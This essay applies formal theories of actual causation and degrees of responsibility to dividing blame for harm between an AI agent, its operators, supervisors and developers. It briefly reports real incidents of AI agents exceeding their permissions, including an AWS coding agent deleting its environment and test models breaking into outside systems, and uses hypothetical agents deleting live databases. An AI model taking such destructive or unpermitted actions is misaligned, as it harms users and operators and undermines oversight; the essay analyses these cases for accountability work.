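# Actual causation and degrees of responsibility as ways to divide an outcome between an AI system and its operators

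## The question and the causal model used to pose it

Actual causation is the relation between a particular outcome and the particular events that caused it. It concerns whether this spark caused this fire, rather than whether sparks cause fires in general. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have defined it formally, and some have used the definitions to build numerical scores. These include degrees of responsibility, which grade how much each event or person contributed. Researchers now apply these scores to AI systems that act on their own, such as software agents that edit code, run commands and call other services. When such an agent does damage, people have usually contributed too. The operator is the person or organisation that configures and deploys the system. The supervisor monitors it while it runs and can stop it. The developer is the organisation that built and trained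 it. Someone reviewing the damage may want to know how much of it each of them controlled.

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 set off an argument of this sort. It lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, the company's own AI coding agent, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, which drew on Financial Times reporting. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources, quoted by TechTarget, said the agent chose to delete and rebuild its environment. A source also told the paper that engineers had let the agent work on the problem "without intervention". Amazon said the cause was "user error", in the form of misconfigured access controls, and "not AI". These accounts could all be true: the access was too broad, the agent deleted something it should have repaired, and nobody stepped in.

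Companies can also reach different verdicts on the same fault. In the summer of 2026, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had reached the real internet during security tests and broken into outside systems. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesman who attributed his company's incident to a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing firm. Irregular confirmed to them that Anthropic had already disclosed the same flaw in the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between the company and its partner, lists checks that either could have made, and concludes that many factors contributed. Anthropic commits to making the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that commitment doesn't establish who caused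 the breach.

### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and a number that measures one of them can easily be mistaken for a measure of another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four. A party is causally responsible for an outcome if it was a cause of it. Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the supervisor's duty to watch. Legal liability exposes a party to punishment or a claim for compensation. Moral responsibility requires that the party was a cause, could in practice have chosen not to be one, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, the party must also have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care.

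Causation is only one element of responsibility, in law as well. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports from a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion of AI agents that a negligence claim generally needs a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. Porter and colleagues hold that causal responsibility is necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability, but sufficient for neither. Vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for an employee's wrong, weakens the claim of necessity a little, since the party that pays need not be the one that caused the harm.

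An AI system can be a cause in this scheme, and it can have tasks, but it cannot bear blame or liability. Porter and colleagues reason that it is not a voluntary actor, because it cannot choose not to act as it does. English law excludes it from liability for a different reason. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has issued a legal statement on unintended AI harms, and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the draft rested on the premise that AI has no legal personality. According to the firm's *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the final version holds that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to find its developer liable.

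So a finding that an agent controlled most of an outcome would not free the people involved from responsibility. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* recounts how Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot misinformed a traveller about a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay.

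The law can also hold one person liable for an outcome that several parties caused. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver pleaded guilty and was the only one held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, although, as Porter and colleagues point out, investigators had documented engineering failures well. The driver's sentence therefore does not measure her causal contribution. McCabe reports in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies to AI agents, especially where intent and knowledge are hard to prove.

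Causal responsibility requires a further distinction, which Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022) draw in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, between general causal statements ("smoking causes cancer") and statements about a single event ("John caused the accident"). A similar distinction applies to control. A supervisor who overrides an agent once a year has little control over its decisions in general, but may still have been the only person able to prevent a particular disaster.

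### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each from the values of others. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, explains the idea with a forest fire. Let *L* = 1 if lightning strikes, *M* = 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match and *F* = 1 if the forest burns, with 0 for the opposite in each case. If the wood is so wet that it takes both to start a fire, the equation is

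*F* = min(*L*, *M*),

the smaller of the two values. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program and runs one way only. Lightning and match together fix the fire, but a fire that starts some other way, from a volcano for instance, does not make lightning strike. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model and hold the background, such as whatever moved the arsonist to act. The equations determine the remaining variables, which Halpern calls endogenous.

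An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations in place. For example, replacing the arsonist's equation with *M* = 0 while keeping the lightning changes the fire's value to min(1, 0) = 0. A counterfactual states what would have happened under such a change. The calculation shows that the counterfactual "had the arsonist not dropped the match, the forest would not have burned" is true in this model. The dropped match is therefore a but-for cause, an event without which the outcome would not have happened. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748, and Halpern describes the but-for test as perhaps the most widely used test of actual causation in tort cases.

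This may look circular, since the equations already contain causal claims. Halpern replies that the equations express what interventions would do, on which people mostly agree, while the open question is what caused this outcome on this occasion. This reply works well for wet wood but less well for an AI agent, because its behaviour under a different prompt or a narrower permission may be unknown until somebody reruns it. Agents can also act differently on two runs from the same starting point. Halpern handles chance by keeping the equations deterministic and putting the randomness in the exogenous variables. He represents uncertainty about those variables, or about the equations themselves, as a probability distribution over several possible models.

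### One harm and three parties

A small model with an operator, an agent and a supervisor needs one variable for each of them and one for the harm:

- *O* = 1 if the operator left live access open;
- *A* = 1 if the agent acted outside its task;
- *N* = 1 if the supervisor did not stop it;
- *H* = 1 if the harm occurred.

The harm requires all three, so *H* = min(*O*, *A*, *N*). For example, an agent assigned to tidy up a test copy of a database might instead send a delete command to the live one. The command fails if live access is closed, and no data are lost if the supervisor cancels it in time. In this example, all three variables equal 1, so the data are lost.

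The model contains two simplifications. First, each party's variable depends only on its own background conditions, so changing one leaves the other two unchanged. A real agent might behave differently if it found that it could not access the live system. Second, *N* = 1 stands for an omission, which the model treats in the same way as an act. Porter and colleagues' framework also includes omissions, by both humans and machines, among the possible causes of a consequence.

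The test is now a matter of changing one variable at a time.

| Intervention | *O* | *A* | *N* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close live access | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the agent to its task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Have the supervisor stop it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing any one of the open access, the agent's action or the supervisor's inaction prevents the harm, so all three are but-for causes. The wet-wood fire has the same structure with one fewer party.

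This is useless for dividing control. Measuring how much harm each intervention removes does not help, because each one removes the entire harm, and the three reductions add up to 3 for a harm of size 1. In this model, each of the three parties could have prevented all of the harm, but none could have produced any of it alone. The model therefore does not fit the Business Times's description of the companies in the chain behind an AI agent, "Each controls a slice, none controls all of it."

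Starting from what the parties could have done, rather than from events, gives the same result. Dastani and Yazdanpanah describe a definition by Bulling and Dastani under which a group is responsible for an outcome if it could have avoided it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group within it could have. Each party here, including the operator, meets that condition alone. Political and moral philosophers use the term "the problem of many hands" for the general difficulty of tracing a collective outcome back to individuals.

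For some purposes, it is enough to list the three causes without dividing the outcome among them. Porter and colleagues deliberately adopt a threshold notion on which a party need only be *a* cause, and so avoid the argument over which cause matters most. An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat can work from the same list, since reliably fixing any one of the three would prevent it. The but-for test gives wrong answers in cases of overdetermination, where two events are each enough to produce the outcome, and of preemption, where one event produces it before a waiting backup can. Neither occurs here, but the test still doesn't show how to divide the outcome among the three causes.

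### What a measure has to add

Whoever builds a causal model has to choose its variables, and in Halpern's framework only endogenous variables can be causes. A model of Sam's lung cancer with no variable for smoking therefore cannot show that smoking caused the cancer. Oxygen is ordinarily part of the background in a model of a forest fire, but it might need its own variable if the fire were on Mount Everest. The model above has no variable for how the developer trained the agent, so the developer cannot be a cause of anything in that model.

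The model's level of detail also matters. Suppose that leaving access open took two decisions, one by the engineer who requested it and one by the manager who approved it. The model now has four but-for causes. A rule that split the harm equally among them would cut the agent's share from a third to a quarter, even though the agent had done the same thing. Halpern regards this dependence as a feature because it makes the dispute about which model describes the world better, as he thinks it should be. That is fair, but the people who draw up the model after an incident may have a stake in what it leaves out.

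The measure also needs a baseline for each party, which is the assumed alternative when that party's contribution is absent. A two-valued variable represents this baseline as 0 without specifying what it is. For the operator, 0 might mean no access, read-only access, or whatever access is customary in the trade. For the agent, it might mean a model that stops and asks, a human engineer with the same permissions, or no agent.

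Amazon's defence depends on the choice of baseline. The company argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool, with or without AI, or with manual action. This compares the agent with another tool or a person holding the same excessive permissions. If the outage would have happened anyway, the access controls made the difference and the agent did not. But if the baseline is an agent that repaired the environment without deleting it, then the agent's behaviour made the difference. Amazon's conclusion requires that the outage would have happened with another tool or a person, but the company wrote only that it *could*.

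A baseline should also be something the party could have done. Dastani and Yazdanpanah require that a responsible agent had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise, a condition they take from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. Their example is a self-driving car with broken brakes and nowhere to turn, which has no such opportunity. A supervisor may not have one either, because setting *N* to 0 in the model takes no time but intervening does. Porter and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. If the delete command ran for half a second, no supervisor could have brought about the situation in the last row of the table.

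We still need a rule for turning counterfactuals into numbers. Three variables with two values each give eight combinations, four of which are in the table. Some rules use only cases in which one party behaves differently from how it actually did, while others also use cases in which two or three do. Rules also differ in whether the parties' numbers must add up to a fixed total. Any rule that uses only the equation and the actual values, and gives no party special treatment, must score the three parties equally, because *O*, *A* and *N* enter the equation in the same way. Anyone who thinks the operator was mostly in control has to add information, such as how likely each party's conduct was or what each of them knew.

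The main families of measures are degrees of responsibility, Shapley shares, information measures of human control, and degrees of blame.

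## Deciding whether the AI, the operator or the supervisor caused an outcome

The but-for test found three causes in the database example because the harm needed all three parties. It fails when the harm had a spare cause. Suppose the operator once wrote a clean-up script that still points at the live database. One night the script and the agent each send a delete command, and either command is enough to wipe the data. Live access is open and the supervisor does nothing, so both facts can stay in the background for now. Let *A* = 1 if the agent sends its command, *S* = 1 if the script sends its command, and *H* = 1 if the data are lost. Then

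*H* = max(*A*, *S*),

the larger of the two values.

If the agent's and the script's delete commands land at the same instant, the loss is overdetermined. If the agent's command lands at 2:59 and the script's at 3:00, when the data are already gone, the agent's command preempts the script's. Either way, cancelling only one command would not have saved the data, because the other would have deleted them. A reviewer who used only the but-for test would therefore conclude that neither command caused the loss. Most people would probably say that both commands caused it in the first case and that only the agent's did in the second.

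### Testing for dependence under altered circumstances

In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed running the but-for test under altered circumstances. The agent's command makes no difference while the script is running, but it would if the script were not. Almost any event matters under some altered circumstances, though, so most of their definition consists of limits on what may change. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out the original version. An event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets these conditions:

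- AC1: The event and the outcome both happened.
- AC2(a): The endogenous variables divide into a group *Z*, which contains *X*, and a group *W* of the rest. For some values of *W*, which need not be the actual ones, changing *X* makes the outcome disappear.
- AC2(b): If *W* keeps those values and *X* goes back to *x*, the outcome returns. It must still occur if we reset any of the other variables in *Z*, in any combination, to their actual values.
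- AC3: No smaller part of the event satisfies AC1 and AC2 by itself.

*Z* contains the variables on the causal path from the event to the outcome, and *W* contains the rest. AC3 matters because an event can combine several things. Halpern notes that without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing also counts as a cause.

For the two simultaneous commands, we can put *S* in *W* and set it to 0. The data then survive if *A* = 0, which satisfies AC2(a), and disappear if *A* = 1, which satisfies AC2(b), so the agent's command is a cause. Swapping *A* and *S* shows that the script's command is also a cause.

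Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2(b) in 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample. In a software version of it, an agent writes a deletion script that nobody runs, and a separate job deletes the data. The unused script should not count as a cause, but it does under the 2001 definition, because the loss would have depended on it if somebody had run it and the job had stayed off. The updated definition also requires the loss to occur when only one of those two changes is made. If the job stays off and nobody runs the script, the data survive, so the script is no longer a cause.

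### Whose command took effect

The equation *H* = max(*A*, *S*) does not distinguish the night on which the agent's command landed a minute early from the night on which both commands landed together. Both commands would be causes, including the one that ran against an empty database. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Halpern concludes that anyone arguing that one event rather than the other was the cause needs a model with a variable whose value depends on which event it was. He compares this to evidence in court, such as the side on which a bullet entered the body, which can show who fired it. For the database, the evidence would be a log showing which command removed the records.

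Let *P* = 1 if the agent's command removes the data and *Q* = 1 if the script's command does. The script can remove the data only if the agent has not already done so:

*P* = *A*

*Q* = min(*S*, 1 − *P*)

*H* = max(*P*, *Q*)

On the night in question, *A*, *S*, *P* and *H* all equal 1, and *Q* equals 0. The agent's command is still a cause, because with *S* set to 0, the data survive if *A* = 0 and disappear if *A* = 1. To test the script's command, we set *A* to 0 and vary *S*. The data survive if *S* = 0 and disappear if *S* = 1, as AC2(a) requires. But under AC2(b) we can reset *Q* to its actual value of 0, and then the data survive even though the script has run. No other way of dividing the variables works either, so the script's command is not a cause.

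Halpern's 2015 modification gives the same result more directly. We may freeze any set of other variables, but only at the values they actually had, and then change the candidate cause. If the outcome disappears, the candidate passes this test. AC1 and AC3 are unchanged, and AC2(b) becomes redundant. Halpern made the change because, when people explain why Suzy broke the bottle, they point to what actually happened, namely that her rock hit it and Billy's did not.

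*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the freezing step with an automated lending decision. A bank checks the credit scores of men and rejects everybody else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. By the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the rejection. As a man she would have failed the credit check, and with better credit she would still have been rejected as a woman. But if we freeze the fact that she did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was a cause of the rejection. Her credit was not a cause, because the bank would still have rejected her without checking it.

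In the preemption case, if we freeze *Q* at 0 and set *A* to 0, neither command removes the data, so the agent's command was a cause. Changing *S* to 0 does not save the data, whichever variables we freeze, because the agent's command has already removed it.

When the commands are simultaneous, however, the cause under the modified definition is the pair "*A* = 1 and *S* = 1", and each command is only part of it. In the simple model with only *A*, *S* and *H*, if *S* is frozen at 1, the data disappear whatever the agent does, and if *A* is frozen at 1, they disappear whatever the script does. The data survive only if both commands change.

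This difference can help an engineer decide what to fix. In the three-party example, the open access, the agent's action and the supervisor's silence are each but-for causes, which Halpern proves are causes under every version of the definition. Fixing any one of them would have prevented the loss. When the modified definition yields a joint cause, as it does for the two commands, the engineer has to fix both. The 2001 and 2005 versions don't show this difference because they list each event as a separate cause in both situations. But "part of a cause" is an odd description of a command that could have wiped the database by itself, and Halpern concedes that calling each command a full cause is arguably an advantage of the older versions.

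### The lawyers' test of sufficiency

Legal scholars have tackled the same cases by asking what was enough to produce the outcome. Under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that actually occurred and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that event. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the idea, and Richard Wright developed it in articles on tort law from 1985 onwards.

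The test agrees with the original Halpern-Pearl definition in many of the cases discussed so far. In the three-party example, the open access, the overreach and the silence form a sufficient set, and removing any one of them would make it insufficient. With two simultaneous commands, each command is a sufficient set by itself, so each is a cause.

Preemption is harder. Wright discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright says the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Similarly, the script would be a cause only if the data still existed at 3:00. Halpern objects that this condition doesn't follow from the test. Once Claire poisons the tea and Pamela drinks it, Pamela is guaranteed to end up dead, whether the poison kills her or something else does first. Likewise, a script that runs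 at 3:00 guarantees an empty database at 3:01. Without a definition of "sufficient", the test doesn't exclude the script as a cause.

Later authors supplied one using the equations. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern stated a version of the test in terms of causal models and gave conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023), Sander Beckers counts a set as sufficient only if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take, and he traces causes link by link. In the model with *P* and *Q*, a chain runs from the agent's command, through that command taking effect, to the loss, but no such chain starts from the script's command, because that command never took effect.

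| Test | Commands land together | Agent's command lands first |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither is a cause | Neither is a cause |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each is a cause | Only the agent's is a cause |
| Halpern's 2015 modification | The pair is one joint cause | Only the agent's is a cause |
| NESS, stated informally | Each is a cause | Depends on what "sufficient" means |
| NESS, traced link by link | Each is a cause | Only the agent's is a cause |

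The second column uses the simple model, and the third uses the one with *P* and *Q*.

### The silence of the supervisor and of everyone else

In the three-party example, the supervisor's silence, *N* = 1, is a but-for cause of the loss. Counting an omission as a cause seems right when somebody had the job of watching, but other people were silent too. Halpern describes a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom forgets to treat a patient called Billy. The other 99 could have treated him and did not, so if the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes of his still being ill.

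Companies that run agents face the same problem. If 100 engineers had permission to halt the agent, any one of them could have prevented the harm, so each engineer's inaction passes the but-for test. Halpern's modified definition doesn't rule any of them out, because these verdicts don't rely on invented circumstances. A reviewer could leave 99 engineers out of the model, as Halpern first suggests for the doctors, but the reviewer would then be deciding whose inaction matters before applying any definition.

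Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, reply that some alternatives are more normal than others. They use "world" to mean a complete assignment of values to the variables. The modeller ranks worlds by how normal they are, and may leave some pairs unranked. An altered world counts in AC2(a) only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. In the hospital example, a world where the assigned doctor treats Billy is more normal than the actual one, and a world where an unassigned doctor steps in is less normal, so only the assigned doctor's omission remains a cause. By the same reasoning, the on-duty supervisor's silence caused the data loss, but the other engineers' silence did not.

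Which party counts as a cause depends on what "normal" means. According to Halpern, the factors include how often something happens, whether it is morally right and whether it follows an agreed convention, and these can conflict. Suppose the supervisor's job is to review the agent's requests, but in practice supervisors approve almost all of them without reading. The supervisor's silence is a cause if normality is judged by duty, but not if it is judged by frequency, because supervisors rarely stop the agent. If the modeller gives weight to both and does not rank the world where the supervisor stops the agent against the actual one, the silence is again not a cause, because an unranked alternative does not count. Judging by frequency would also make an agent less of a cause the more often it exceeded its task.

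Critics can fairly object that this makes a causal verdict depend on norms. Halpern acknowledges a related worry that the modeller has too much freedom, since ranking the actual world as more normal than every relevant alternative makes any causal claim false. He answers that psychology and law constrain the ranking. For instance, if a seat belt meets the legal standard for strength but breaks in an extreme crash, the crash is legally to blame, not the belt. However, the companies that deploy AI agents often write the rules for them. An operator whose own policy permitted broad access could argue that leaving access open was normal, and so not a cause. The reasoning may also be circular. Porter and colleagues treat causation as one of the conditions for moral responsibility. If a finding that the supervisor caused the loss already depends on the assumption that the supervisor had a duty to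 act, it cannot be independent evidence for blame.

Ranking also reproduces a legal doctrine that operators might want to invoke. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly throws a cigarette into it, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire. If Bob throws the cigarette maliciously, the law no longer treats her spill as a cause, because his deliberate act intervened. An operator who left access open might argue that the agent acted like the malicious Bob, but that would be hard to reconcile with Porter and colleagues' view that an AI system is not a voluntary actor. The doctrine also covers very improbable events, so the operator could instead argue that nobody would have expected an agent to do this. The strength of that argument would depend on how often similar agents had overreached before.

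### Disputes over the choice of model

A modeller can change a verdict by adding a variable, without changing the ranking. Under the modified definition, the two commands that arrived together form one joint cause. Suppose we add a variable *B* that equals 1 if only the script's command arrives, so that *B* = min(*S*, 1 − *A*) and *H* = max(*A*, *B*). The events of the night are unchanged, and *B* is 0 because both commands arrived. If we freeze *B* at 0 and cancel the agent's command, the data survive. The agent's command is now a cause by itself, and the script's is no longer part of any cause. The earlier versions of the definition give the same result in this model. The new variable has in effect turned overdetermination into preemption. An operator could choose this model to clear the script, while a developer could clear the agent by instead adding a variable that equals 1 if only the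 agent's command arrives.

Halpern, who gives the example with lightning and a match, considers this an advantage. He argues that someone who includes only that variable has shown that they care only about whether the lightning was a cause. That is reasonable when a single investigator has a single question, but less reassuring when the parties disagree about the question. His earlier paper, *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014), warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse.

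The way a log records events can also change what counts as a cause. Suppose the operator sends the agent's traffic through gateway 2 rather than gateway 1, and both lead to the same database. If the model has one variable for which gateway the command used, the operator's choice of route is not a cause of the deletion. If it has a separate yes-or-no variable for each gateway, we can hold "went through gateway 1" at "no" while switching the route away from gateway 2. The command then doesn't reach the database, so the choice of route counts as a cause. Halpern discusses the same structure using a train and two tracks that rejoin. He avoids the unwanted verdict by appealing to normality, since a train that vanishes where the tracks split is less normal than one that arrives.

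Whether something counts as a cause can also depend on which values the variables can take. Halpern's example of two companies polluting a river can be adapted to an overloaded server. Suppose the agent sends 100,000 requests a minute and the operator's script sends 60,000. If the server fails at 120,000, each is a but-for cause. If it fails at 50,000, either alone would have been enough, and they are a joint cause under the modified definition. If it fails at 80,000, the agent's traffic alone would have been enough but the script's would not, so only the agent's traffic is a cause under the modified definition. Under the older versions, the answer at 80,000 depends on what else the agent could have done. If it could only run at full speed or not at all, the script is not a cause. If someone could have throttled it to 40,000 requests, even though nobody did, the script is a cause, because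 at that rate the script's traffic would have decided whether the server failed.

Causal verdicts depend on the model used, so *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) stresses that whoever picks the model has to justify it. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), which applies the Halpern-Pearl definition to system accountability, recommends discussing each causal model and ideally having it peer reviewed. For an agent deployment, the operator and developer could agree on the variables before either knows which choice will favour it.

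Agreement on the variables and equations may still not be enough to identify the cause. Suppose an agent never tries to delete anything, and a supervisor revokes its permission to delete anyway. The data survive if the agent holds back or the permission is gone, so the outcome is the larger of two values, as it was with the two delete commands. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, revoking the permission is a cause of the data's survival, and under the modified definition it is part of a joint cause with the agent's restraint. Most people would deny that the revocation saved the data. Halpern considered a case of the same form, in which a bodyguard uses an antidote but the poisoner changes his mind, and concluded that there must be more to causality than the equations. This matters whenever a company claims that its safeguards prevented harm, because a causal model can count a safeguard as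 a cause, or part of one, even if the agent never attempted the harmful act.

In one variant, every version of the definition gives the wrong answer unless it takes normality into account. The agent runs a risky command only because the operator has put it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and no damage occurs. If we hold the command fixed and remove the sandbox, damage occurs, so the definition counts the sandbox as a cause of the good outcome. But without the sandbox the agent would not have run the command, so there would have been no damage anyway.

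### Rival definitions

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the best hope is to show that a definition is useful. Other researchers keep proposing alternatives. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) cites six earlier papers as examples of definitions based on structural equations alone.

Beckers's version, called CNESS for "counterfactual NESS", adds to the link-by-link test a requirement that a cause make a difference to the chain. There must be an alternative to the event that would not have caused the same outcome along the same route or any part of it. Suppose the agent stays idle and the script deletes the data at 3:00. The agent's idleness left the data in place, which let the script's command take effect, which caused the loss. The link-by-link test therefore gives the absurd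 result that the agent caused the loss by failing to delete the data first. Under CNESS, the agent's idleness is not a cause, because deleting the data at 2:59 would have caused the loss along part of the same route.

Beckers also argues that Halpern's modified definition counts too many things as causes. Suppose the agent again drafts a deletion script that nobody runs, but a nightly job now starts only if the operator has not pressed "run". The operator doesn't press it, and the nightly job deletes the data. If there had been no draft and the operator had pressed "run", the data would have survived. Neither change alone would have saved the data, so under Halpern's definition the unused draft is part of a joint cause. Under CNESS it is not a cause. A developer defending the agent would have good reason to prefer CNESS, and Beckers seems right that the unused draft did not cause the deletion.

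Some definitions of causation start from an ordered record of actions. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) builds on an earlier definition of this kind, in which the primary cause is the action that made the outcome true, provided that nothing later reversed it. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible count as indirect causes. This definition handles the 2:59 command without counterfactuals and suits agents' logs. But it assumes that actions happen one at a time, so it cannot handle two simultaneous commands. It also counts only recorded actions as causes, so a supervisor who did nothing could not be a cause unless the record listed the silence as an action.

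Causes are also hard to compute in large systems. Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause under his simplified definition is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. A model with 30 variables has more than a billion sets of variables that one could freeze, and an agent's run can contain far more than 30 steps. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that IBM's RuleBase platform, which marks the causes of errors in hardware designs, computes an approximate set of causes for this reason. Urbaniak and colleagues sample the sets instead of searching them all, which risks missing a rare set that would have revealed a cause. They also criticize definitions of actual causation for being all-or-nothing, a limitation that Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility was meant to address.

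## Grading responsibility by counting the changes that would make a party decisive

Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election by 11 votes to 0. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, each of the 11 voters is a cause of his victory, and so is each of his six supporters if he wins 6–5. Most people would still say that a single voter bears less responsibility for the landslide. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, capture this difference with a score, the degree of responsibility. A party that did not cause the outcome scores 0. A party that did cause it scores

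1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables whose values would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. The changes must satisfy AC2(a) and AC2(b), so they are the same altered circumstances that show the party to be a cause in the first place.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch to Mr. G, making it 6–5, before any one remaining supporter's vote could decide the result. So *k* = 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the vote were 1,001 to 0, each would score 1/501. In the 6–5 election, any of Mr. B's six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. His five opponents score 0, because they did not cause his victory.

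In the database example, the agent's and the script's delete commands arrive together, and cancelling either one makes the other decisive, so each scores 1/2. In the three-party example, the open access, the agent's action and the supervisor's silence are each already decisive, so the operator, the agent and the supervisor all score 1. The score doesn't improve on the but-for test there, because it does so only when the outcome would still have happened without one of its causes.

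Chockler and Halpern also propose the score as a measure of fault tolerance, which is probably its clearest use. If three separate safeguards would each have blocked the agent's command, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for the survival of the data, because all three would have had to fail for the data to be lost. A safeguard with a degree of 1 had no backup. Chockler reports that the full calculation is intractable for all but very small systems, but becomes manageable when limited to causes above a chosen score.

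### An AI classifier on a panel

Suppose a company lets an agent take a risky action only if at least two members of a three-member panel approve it. The members are an AI classifier and two human reviewers. All three approve an action that turns out to be harmful. No single vote made a difference, since the other two would have been enough. But if one member had refused, each of the other two would have been decisive, so *k* = 1 and each member scores 1/2. If only two members had approved, they would each score 1 and the member who refused would score 0.

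If the classifier has two votes and each human has one, and approval still requires two votes, the classifier can approve an action by itself, which neither human can do. Suppose all three approve again. The classifier would become decisive if one human refused, because only one vote would be left without it. A human would become decisive if the classifier refused, because the action would then need both human votes. Each member is one change away from being decisive, so all three still score 1/2.

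The formula gives this result because *k* counts variables, whatever their voting weight. Reversing the classifier's two votes is one change, and so is reversing a human's single vote. The formula also uses only the smallest number of changes that would make a party decisive, and leaves out how many combinations of the other parties' votes would do so. The classifier is decisive if at least one human refuses, while each human is decisive only if the classifier refuses and the other human approves.

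Halpern gives a more extreme example in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. Two voters control 8 and 3 votes. They may split their votes between candidates, but both give all of them to Mr. B. The larger voter scores 1. The smaller voter scores 1/2, because the 3 votes would decide the election if the larger voter split 4–4. The smaller voter would still score 1/2 if the totals were 1,000 and 1, because splitting the 1,000 evenly still counts as one change. If the rules forbid splitting, the smaller voter is not a cause and scores 0.

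Halpern calls the definition "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests several alternatives. The score could fall exponentially, as 1/2^*k*, but this wouldn't change the panel's scores. The modeller could weight each variable and use 1/(1 + the total weight of the variables that change). Chockler and Halpern's earlier formula divides the party's own weight by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of changes that would make the party decisive. Halpern also considers scoring a party by the proportion of possible changes to the others' conduct that would make it decisive. On the panel, the two members not being scored could have voted in three other ways. All three would make the classifier decisive, but only one would make a given human decisive.

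| Rule | Classifier (two votes) | Each human (one vote) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(*k* + 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2^*k* | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Halpern's weights | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chockler and Halpern's weights | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Proportion of changes | 1 | 1/3 |

The last three rules all score the classifier above the humans, but by different amounts. The proportion rule also gives the classifier the full score of a but-for cause, even though the humans could have approved the action without it. Halpern writes that he has not explored what this rule implies.

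Weights are easy to choose when the parties have votes, but somebody would have to invent them for an operator who left access open and a supervisor who stayed silent. Weights would also change nothing in the three-party example, because they affect the score only when some other variable has to change. The same limitation appears in an example from Chockler and Halpern, in which one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. As they describe the case, the porch would have survived either load alone, so both people are but-for causes and each scores 1 with or without weights. Chockler and Halpern instead give each person a degree of 1/2 and offer weights as a way to assign more responsibility to the first.

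A party's degree of responsibility also depends on how the model groups people. If one variable stands for voter 1 in the 11–0 election and a second stands for the other ten voters together, voter 1's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. A reviewer's score on a large approval committee could therefore triple because the modeller used a single variable for the rest of the committee.

### Whether to count variables held at their actual values

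Researchers have published different versions of *k*, and the difference matters in cases of preemption, such as the night when the agent's command landed a minute before the script's. *Q* records whether the script removed the data, and its actual value that night was 0. The loss can be made to depend on the agent either by stopping the script, which changes *S*, or by holding *Q* at 0, which leaves every variable at its actual value.

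The formal definition in the 2004 paper counts only variables whose values change. Holding *Q* at 0 therefore doesn't count as a change, so *k* = 0 and the agent scores 1. Chockler and Halpern derive the same score for Suzy, whose rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, but their introduction gives her 1/2. They explain in a later example that holding the variable fixed may describe an unreasonable situation, in which Suzy does not throw and Billy's perfectly aimed rock somehow misses. The database equivalent is a script that runs against a full database and deletes nothing. If the modeller rules out such situations, the only way left to make the agent decisive is to stop the script, so the agent's score falls to 1/2 while the script's stays at 0.

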